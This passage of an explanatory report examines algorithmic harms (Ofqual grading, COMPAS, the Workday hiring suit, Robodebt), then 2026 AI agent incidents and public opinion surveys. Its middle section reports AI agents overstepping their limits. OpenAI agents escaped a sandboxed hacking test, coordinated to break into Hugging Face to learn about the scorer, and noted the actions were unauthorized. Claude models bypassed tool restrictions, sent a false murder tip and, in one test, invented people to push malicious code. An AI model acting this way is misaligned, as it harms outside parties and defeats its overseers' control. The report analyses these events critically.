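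Students protested in the streets, and much of their anger was about class. Carr reported in *A level results 2020* that Ofqual's own analysis showed poorer pupils' grades had fallen by a larger margin. Ofqual answered in *Annex Q* that the adjustments were similar across social groups. It wrote that it had cut better-off students' grades more at A and A*, and poorer students' grades more at the lower grades. That answer was about averages over large groups, while students were complaining about being marked down for the school they had attended.

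Within days Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue the results, giving students the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* says this was because calculated grades "did not command public confidence". Students whose calculated grade was higher kept it, so grades rose overall, which Ofqual had wanted to avoid.

On 26 August Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But the model had worked as designed. Ministers had asked for results in line with earlier years, and Ofqual had built a model to produce them. *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, an article from the higher education think tank HEPI, had warned before results day that a "largely historically-based" model might overrule as many as 30% of the schools' grades. Johnson's phrase shifted the blame from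 the people who had chosen the model to the model itself. Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener, that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmers, fits this case well. Someone who took "mutant algorithm" literally would want tighter control over algorithms, but the students had needed ministers to make a different decision.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use for decisions about bail, treatment and sentencing. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been rearrested within two years. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% had received such a score, compared with 23%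 of white defendants who did not reoffend. The opposite error was more common among white defendants. Of those who did reoffend, 48% had a low score, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups, which could be true even if these counts were correct. By Northpointe's measure, it was roughly true. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so a judge could read a score the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants, especially those the score wrongly marks as future criminals.

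A score can rarely meet both measures when one group reoffends at a higher rate than the other, though both seem necessary for fairness. The two invented groups below differ only in their reoffending rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and would reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged and would not | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who would reoffend | 60% | 60% |
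| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 17% |

A flag means the same in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone in group A who would stay out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get a flag. The arithmetic leaves no choice. If p is the share of a group who would reoffend, S the share of reoffenders flagged and V the share of flagged people who would reoffend, then

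false positive rate = S × (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p).

If S and V are equal across groups, the false positive rate rises with p, so it differs between groups unless they have the same p or the score produces no false alarms.

A court could equalize the false positive rates by lowering the threshold for group B. Suppose it then flagged 240 of the 300 people in group B who would reoffend and 280 of the 700 who would not. The false positive rate would be 40%, with 160 more people in group B wrongly flagged than before. Only 46% of the 520 people flagged in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. More testing cannot determine whether this difference is worse than unequal false positive rates.

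*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in those rates remains. A more serious weakness is that COMPAS, like some other tools, was tested against arrests, so some of the racial difference in measured reoffending may reflect differences in policing.

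The analysis also compares scores with later arrests, not sentences given with and without a score, so it cannot establish how many people spent longer in jail because of COMPAS. The analysis did not lead anyone to withdraw the tool. A few weeks after the article appeared, Wisconsin's supreme court let the state's judges keep using it, provided they received a written warning about its limits.

### A hiring case still before the court

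Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that use Workday's software, and he says they all turned him down. He sued Workday in February 2023. One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

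In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let people over 40 join Mobley's age claim as a group. At that stage the court asks little more than whether the allegations are plausible and similar enough to hear together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) does not find that the software is biased. The central question of whether the tools have a disparate impact, meaning they put older applicants at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it, is still open.

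Workday denies the claims and told Reuters that its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits, according to the Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A trait left out of a formula can still affect the result, because other information can stand in for it. In June 2026 Lin allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities through such proxies, such as gaps in employment history. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether federal age discrimination law covers this kind of claim by job applicants, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

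On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday has withdrawn nothing, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

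Comparing employers gives limited support to either side. Most job applications fail at any employer, so a hundred rejections are weak evidence against an algorithm, and similar accounts from applicants to employers without the feature do not show that the feature is harmless. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advanced with the feature on and with it off. According to Workday, the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

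### Causes, frequency and trust

Such investigations are good at tracing causes, particularly when investigators can compel evidence. The Robodebt inquiry received over 958,000 documents from the Australian government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Its report could therefore show how officials set aside doubts about the scheme's legality, which no test of the software would have revealed.

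Much of the harm began when institutions used a convenient substitute for what they wanted to know. One used a yearly average instead of fortnightly income, and another used a school's record instead of a student's ability. Wiener's bottle factory example illustrates the same mistake. Human involvement did not prevent the harm. Dutch officials reviewed the flagged files, and American judges were free to disregard COMPAS. Legislators have since required human oversight for some systems, but it helps little if reviewers cannot see why the system produced its result or if the rules that apply after review are harsh.

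Even conclusions about causes need some caution, because inquiries study failures, and a convenient proxy or an ignored warning may be just as common in systems that work well. Nobody has compared these cases with a similar group of successful ones. The investigations also don't usually measure how often people made the same decisions badly before the software was introduced. Ofqual's experience suggests that this comparison might not clearly favor people, since the human-assigned grades that were the alternative to its model were too generous on average.

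The number of known scandals is also a poor guide to how common such harm is, because no public record shows how many systems are in use or how many people each one misjudges. Robodebt became visible partly because hundreds of thousands of people received the same kind of letter, based on one simple rule, and could compare their cases and check the debt claimed against their payslips. Rejected job applicants have no such figure to check. Claims Journal notes that most large US employers use hiring software but lawsuits over it are rare, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when software has assessed them. The known cases could be exceptional, or they could be the most visible part of a common problem.

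Changes in public trust are even harder to infer from these events. Ofqual inferred a loss of public confidence from protests by students, but they had university places at stake and were not a representative sample of the public. People who were furious about Robodebt might have come to distrust computers, welfare officials or the ministers who defended the scheme. Only experiments that show a failure to some people and not to others can separate these reactions, or test whether distrust of one algorithm spreads to others.

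## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the dispute over the word rogue

The Robodebt average, the Dutch risk model and the English grading formula each only produced a result, and institutions did the harm by acting on it. In 2026 two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI agents under test had themselves broken into other organisations' computers, and that one had sent a false murder tip to a police website. No employee had told the agents to do these things, and many journalists wrote that AI had gone rogue.

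### A number and a chain of actions

A parole scoring program runs once for each case, taking in data and producing a probability, while an AI agent works in a loop. A language model receives a task and writes a next step, such as a command to run or a web page to open. Other software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which writes the next one, and this can go on for days. The model usually also writes working notes, called a chain of thought, which its developers can store and read.

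The loop matters more here than the model does. A company could use the same language model only to rate job applications from 1 to 10. It would then be a predictive algorithm that could misjudge an applicant. Once it has a loop and a connection to other computers, it can change things itself, and its mistakes can affect people who have no dealings with the company. Their safety depends on which computers the agent can reach, what permissions it has, and whether anyone is watching, rather than on where a threshold is set.

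### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than its public products have to find out what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

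The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which had no solution. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and reached the internet. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging system. Other agents copied private test data into a public dataset. From 13 July, agents also gained access to OpenAI's own research computers.

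Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later but did not connect it with the attack until 20 July. It announced its involvement the next day and said that its customers' data were unaffected.

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents delegated parts of their work in turn. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

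METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer, rather than to steal answers. A published paper about the test had led them to assume that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so days of hacking could not have raised their scores.

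OpenAI wanted skilled models but rewarded passing scores, which are an imperfect substitute for skill. Norbert Wiener's hypothetical bottle factory went wrong in a similar way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Other causes, according to OpenAI, were that the agents persisted at impossible tasks, sent unauthorised messages and readily adopted one another's goals.

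The agents' notes include doubts about what they were doing. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Another held off running unauthorised code until a third agent posted the word GO and a six-minute deadline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, METR's report as posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes an agent that called the plan malicious and did not take part.

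People had also missed chances to prevent the attack, which took only a few days. An OpenAI team first saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. When agent activity crashed an internal system on 4 July, the people who dealt with the crash did not know what that team's discovery meant. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as an admission that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

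METR's inquiry had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. METR also did not check OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, though a company has little reason to invent its own failures.

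### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious events. Claude models had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

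Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted the false tip. On 18 July its job was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to the Associated Press article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information from the public. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

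CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The department replied that homicide cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude looks for a way past a restriction that blocks its task. That explanation fits the case of the data behind a fee much better than the case of the murder tip. Telling a program to invent tasks for random live web pages and then perform them comes close to telling it to fill in forms. In a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, which is a clearer overstep.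 Anthropic said it was changing its training. It also cut off live web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

The company considered all of this much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet.

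The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a more serious incident with a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, according to the institute's report, as quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

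It is hard to tell from these reports how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Nine of 43 runs is a high rate, but the institute was testing hacking skill without the safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as bad as the four break-ins. But it closely reviewed only the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and in most of the rest the model probably had no way to reach anyone.

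### The case against "rogue"

In September the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. The agency's own article *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) had referred to OpenAI's "rogue models" at the end of July.

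Anika Collier Navaroli quotes the warning in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* and supports it with a story about a young relative who worked out a hotel's wi-fi password to play a game, which nobody would describe as escaping containment. She argues that when companies give software human traits, they remove accountability for the flaws that people designed into it, and that journalists who borrow the language make this worse. A sentence such as "AI goes rogue" makes the software the culprit and leaves out the people who set impossible tasks, weakened the safeguards and overlooked the warnings in May.

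Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. He still takes the incidents seriously. One of his complaints is that OpenAI seems to have known for months before telling anyone that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has made a legal version of the argument. He told a Reuters event on 25 September that humanlike language about agents was an attempt to shield companies from liability, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, people don't ask, "what do we do about the tool?" The commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

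California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes and take away any profits from the risky practices. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then withheld details from investigators (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

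No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't help show that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the problem, because if every lab had identified it, OpenAI could expect to face it too.

### The case for having a word

Ferguson's comparison leaves out the most important fact, that nobody told the tools to do what they did. OpenAI had asked its agents to break into practice software and had tried to seal them in. They broke out, attacked a company that had nothing to do with the task, and kept going for days, in some cases after writing down that they were probably exceeding their instructions. Whatever one believes about machine minds, this is different from a wrong exam grade, and people need a way to describe the difference.

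The usual words for software trouble are poor substitutes for "rogue". "Bug" and "malfunction" suggest that a program failed at something, but these agents were good at breaking into computers. "Misuse" implies that a person misused them. OpenAI's phrase, "misaligned model activity", is more accurate, but it would mean little to most newspaper readers. Two months after her agency's warning, Boone wrote for the Associated Press that OpenAI's system had hacked another company "on its own". She ascribed no feelings to it, but she needed to tell readers that no person had ordered the attack. "Rogue" can also convey that, and people already use it for things without minds, such as rogue waves.

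Softer language can mislead as well. A reader who hears only of a testing error will imagine a minor oversight and won't learn that hundreds of agents organised an attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. This is her personal view, but if she is even partly right, playing the event down would be harmful.

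The word "rogue" also does not always remove the company from the story. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports in a single sentence that the agents "went rogue" and that California is suing their maker. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) refers to a "rogue AI incident" in an article about what the company left out of its report. California's complaint uses language as humanlike as any in the headlines, describing models that "cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors", and makes this an argument against OpenAI. Navaroli could reply that many people see only the headline. That is possible, but neither side offers data on whom readers blame.

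### Acting without authority and having a will

Much of the dispute arises because people use "rogue" to make two different claims. The first is that an agent acted outside what its makers and users had authorised. Investigators can check this by comparing the agent's instructions with a record of its actions, and it is true of some of the incidents and doubtful for others. The second is that the agent has a will of its own, which investigators cannot establish from a log of commands.

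| Incident | What people asked for | Did the agent exceed it? | What people did wrong or risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break into practice software in isolation | Yes, and some agents' notes acknowledge it | Included impossible tasks, weakened safeguards, missed warnings |
| Four Claude break-ins | Security exercises described as simulations | Uncertain | Connected the exercises to the internet by mistake |
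| UK government test | Retrieve data from a simulated network | Yes, in 9 of 43 runs | Left the internet on with safeguards off |
| Philadelphia tip | Make up and perform tasks on random web pages | Arguably not | Sent the agent to live sites |

The owners of the systems in the four Claude break-ins had not agreed to an attack, but whether Claude went beyond its instructions depends on how much evidence it had that the targets were real. "Rogue" is a poor description of an agent that carries out an exercise as instructed on a computer that somebody connected by accident. The word fits the Philadelphia tip even less, though the tip was false and the police were right to object.

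The evidence for a will is much weaker. Agents wrote of a "swarm", and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others, but language models learn from human writing and would produce such phrases whether or not they felt anything. Their behaviour is better evidence. They pursued an aim for days, changed tactics when something failed and divided up the work, so it is useful to describe them as having goals, at least in the sense that a chess program has the goal of winning.

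Those goals came from the task and from training. The agents' interest in the scorer looks like one of Arthur Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", except that the rule behind it came from training rather than from a programmer, and OpenAI worked out the causes afterwards. The best evidence against Samuel is that some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather passwords and access for the group, though the group used these mainly to try to pass the test. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents resented their makers, as Čapek's robots did, or wanted freedom for its own sake.

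The incidents therefore support the limited but serious claim that current agents can cross limits their makers meant to hold, and can do so in large groups and knowingly, in the sense that their own notes record it. Under strict definitions, a developer has lost control only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI did not lose control in that sense, because it stopped the runs. California uses "loss-of-control" more loosely.

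Neither claim settles who is responsible. A dog has a will and bites without orders, and its owner may still have to pay. An attack that nobody ordered can also be foreseeable, especially if similar behaviour has already appeared in training. But responsibility also depends on the type of law. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agreed at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" that agents' actions are not independent of their creators. But Ohm warned that US hacking law requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and at Hugging Face no person seems to have intended it. Consumer protection law does not have this gap, which helps explain Ferguson's confidence.

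The wi-fi story supports the same conclusion. The child was too young to be held responsible, but still wanted to play and logged on without asking. An adult could say all of that and still expect the hotel to choose better passwords.

### Why both kinds of system are "AI" in the news

News organisations use the term "AI" for both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and software that ranks job applicants. There is some justification for this, because both kinds of system usually learn from data, the same language model can serve as either, and the common legal definitions of AI cover systems that produce predictions as well as systems that act. Headlines also have little room for distinctions.

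Researchers and official bodies combine them too. The news study by Allaham and colleagues put ordinary breakdowns and rogue AI into a single category. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of many kinds of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies Claude's break-ins as a malfunction caused by wrongly configured tests. That description includes the human mistake, but it doesn't distinguish the break-ins from an ordinary software fault, such as a grading program loading the wrong file.

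The shared label encourages people to apply evidence to systems it doesn't fit. Louisiana's parole scoring system only produces a score. It doesn't run in a loop and can't take actions, so the attack on Hugging Face is no reason to expect it to do anything else. Evidence about institutions carries over more easily from one case to another. OpenAI rewarded a convenient substitute for what it wanted and resumed testing after its own staff had seen signs of trouble, much as the Australian government kept using an average that critics had already shown to be wrong. Someone who reads about the agents and then has more doubts about the assurances that come with a hiring tool may be making a reasonable inference about organisations, even if they express it as a fear of AI.

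## What surveys of the public and of experts find

Surveys are more direct evidence of public opinion than newspaper counts and scandals. In surveys about AI, large majorities want a human involved in important decisions and worry about AI escaping human control. The size of each majority depends heavily on which alternatives the pollster offered, and neither is a good guide to what people will do.

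### Who should make the decision

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University, surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The survey covered five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision in these cases without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would give AI no role.

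Some of the others would accept AI as an assistant. About a third (34%) would let it help with hiring if it did not make the final decision, and 26% would let it help with parole. Fewer than 10% would hand over the parole decision completely, so at most 36% of Americans accept AI in parole in any role. At least a tenth chose none of these answers.

Louisiana's parole law lets a score alone end a case, which is the role that had the least support in the survey. But the survey asked about "AI", while Louisiana uses a scoring formula. Someone who pictures a chatbot deciding who leaves prison might feel differently about a weighted list of past convictions.

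Most people also want a human involved when a pollster tells them to assume that the AI is more accurate. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 randomly selected US adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March. It asked what they would rely on if it were "proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading medical scans. Of the respondents, 81% chose a combination of the two, 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose the AI alone.

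Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes this as a sign of how little Americans trust AI. That explanation fits the 14% better than the 81%. The interviewers said that the AI was more accurate than a human, but they didn't say it was more accurate than a human and an AI together. A patient could reasonably expect two readers with different weaknesses to miss less than one reader would, and in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists who used AI caught more cancers than radiologists who did not. That expectation isn't always right, though, since the machine alone did better than Berger and colleagues' tie-breaker.

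Ipsos (2026) got a very different result on a similar subject when it asked Americans on 28 and 29 July whether they would trust humans, AI, humans using AI, or none of these to read medical test results. Of those asked, 59% chose humans, 33% humans using AI and 18% AI. The figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently give more than one answer.

Support for having doctors and AI work together was 81% in the Quinnipiac poll and 33% in the Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac described the AI as proven and made people pick one arrangement. Ipsos gave no assurance that the AI was accurate, and someone who trusts doctors with or without AI may have ticked "humans". A hospital could cite Quinnipiac to show that patients want doctors and AI to work together, or Ipsos to show that they want doctors.

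Comparisons within the Ipsos poll are safer because the wording is the same for every task. The share for humans using AI was 42% for analysing business data, 36% for identifying potential criminal activity and 29% for screening job applicants.

### How well people think AI does the job

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that is at least as good. Many people who prefer a human do not believe the algorithm is that good.

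Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a survey with Bentley University in which Americans still rated AI worse than people at every task asked about in both 2023 and 2026. But the share who think AI does worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, mostly because more people now think AI does about as well. It hardly changed for hiring recommendations.

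From 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to compare today's AI with people who do the same work professionally. Each respondent rated a random 15 of 22 abilities, including these four.

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting weather patterns | 33% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% | 18% |
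| Choosing job candidates | 12% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 10% | 57% | 23% |

Of the four, AI does best on weather, where the work is pure prediction and anyone can check the result the next day. Judging a court case includes deciding what somebody deserves, which differs from the tasks at which formulas have beaten experts. Choosing job candidates is partly a prediction about who will do well, and formulas have a good record at prediction. But that record doesn't guarantee that any product now on sale works well, so the 50% may be right to doubt the software an employer actually uses, even if they are wrong about formulas in general.

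People expect AI to improve much more at medicine than at justice. When asked about a decade from now, 31% thought AI would be better than professionals at diagnosis and 34% thought it would be worse. For court cases, the figures were 13% and 52%.

Doubts about fairness probably matter as well as doubts about skill. In the same poll, 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 56% trusted it not much or not at all. These figures are hard to interpret without answers to the same question about people. Ipsos asked about both AI and people in a spring 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI. Across those countries, 55% trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, and the same share trusted people not to.

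### How worried people are about losing control

In Quinnipiac University's second poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another poll that month asked how large the risk was, and about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

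These questions measure different things. A person can be very concerned about a disaster and still think it unlikely, as many nervous airline passengers do. An answer of "moderate risk" is closer to an estimate of probability, but one person may mean 5% by it and another 50%.

Concern about rogue AI looks weaker when people have to choose between fears. Quinnipiac University also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters choosing between loss of control and AI disrupting the economy leaned towards the economy as the bigger concern.

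A poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, published in October, let people rate several government priorities separately. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". If he had been asked to choose only one fear, he would probably have chosen losing his job.

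Most people regard loss of control as a serious problem, but many of them don't consider it the most serious one. Some who want "human control" may be thinking of laws like Louisiana's rather than of rogue AI.

Much of the worry is about the people in charge of AI. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac University had asked in March whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests, and 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% did not know enough to say. In terms of Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, people doubt the makers' benevolence at least as much as the machine's ability, and a more accurate algorithm would not remove their doubt about the makers.

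### Other countries

People in OECD countries more often expected AI to make government more efficient than to make it fair. In 2025, the OECD asked them to rate from 0 to 10 their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, and OECD (2026) counts answers of 6 or more as confident. On average, 43% were confident that AI would bring services better suited to individual needs and 42% that it would cut costs. Fewer were confident that agencies would treat people fairly and without bias (35%), be open about where they use AI (34%) or protect personal data (32%).

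People were almost evenly split on whether humans would keep oversight and the final say in critical areas, with 37% confident and 36% not. They were predicting what governments would do, not stating a preference. Someone who wants a human in the loop may have no confidence that officials will provide one, which would be understandable after Robodebt or the Dutch childcare affair.

About a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or did not know, and 35% were not confident of any of the six outcomes. That share was above 40% in both Iceland and the United Kingdom. The averages give each country equal weight, whatever its population.

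Britons have similar fears about AI to Americans. YouGov ran two online polls in December 2025, of 1,287 and 1,187 UK adults. It found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and 72% would never trust it to act for them without first approving each action. Only 14% trusted AI a lot or somewhat to make decisions or take actions. Separate samples answered the general questions about AI and the questions about AI taking action, so the results cannot show whether the people who fear for humanity are also the ones who want to approve every step.

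People in Southeast Asia are more hopeful about AI. Stanford HAI reports that in the 30-country Ipsos survey, excitement was more common than nervousness in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore. Across all 30 countries, 59% of people thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said that these products made them nervous, with many agreeing with both statements. The share of people who trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly ranges from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore.

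Comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons within one. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which the AI Index also uses, found very high trust in AI at work in countries such as Nigeria and India. But it was an online survey, and the Nigerians who answered were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

Trust in government may account for some of the variation between individuals. The OECD found that people who trust public institutions tend to be more positive about government use of AI, though countries with high trust are not reliably more positive than others. In the United States, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, Rutgers reports, the figures were 44% and 56%, while the national figure was still 46%. Both parties were judging the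 same technology, but the presidency had changed hands in between, so many people were probably partly rating those in power.

### Where experts and the public differ

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences, and published the comparison in April 2025. The table, with figures from the AI Index, shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a positive effect on each area over the next 20 years.

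| Area | US adults | AI experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
| The economy | 21% | 69% | 48 |
| Medical care | 44% | 84% | 40 |
| Criminal justice | 19% | 32% | 13 |
| News | 10% | 18% | 8 |
| Elections | 9% | 11% | 2 |

The experts are far more hopeful than the public about AI in work and medicine, but two-thirds of them did not expect it to improve criminal justice, the area that includes parole scores. Their views give limited support to dismissing public doubts about such scores as ignorance.

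Some of the gap between the public and AI experts may come from the experts' greater knowledge, and some from their circumstances. The experts chose the field, many earn their living from it, and they may be thinking about what AI does for skilled professionals. 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

Experts are calmer than the public about AI even though they generally expect it to progress faster. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from LEAP, its panel of AI experts, with the public's on 68 questions. Where the two groups differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%.

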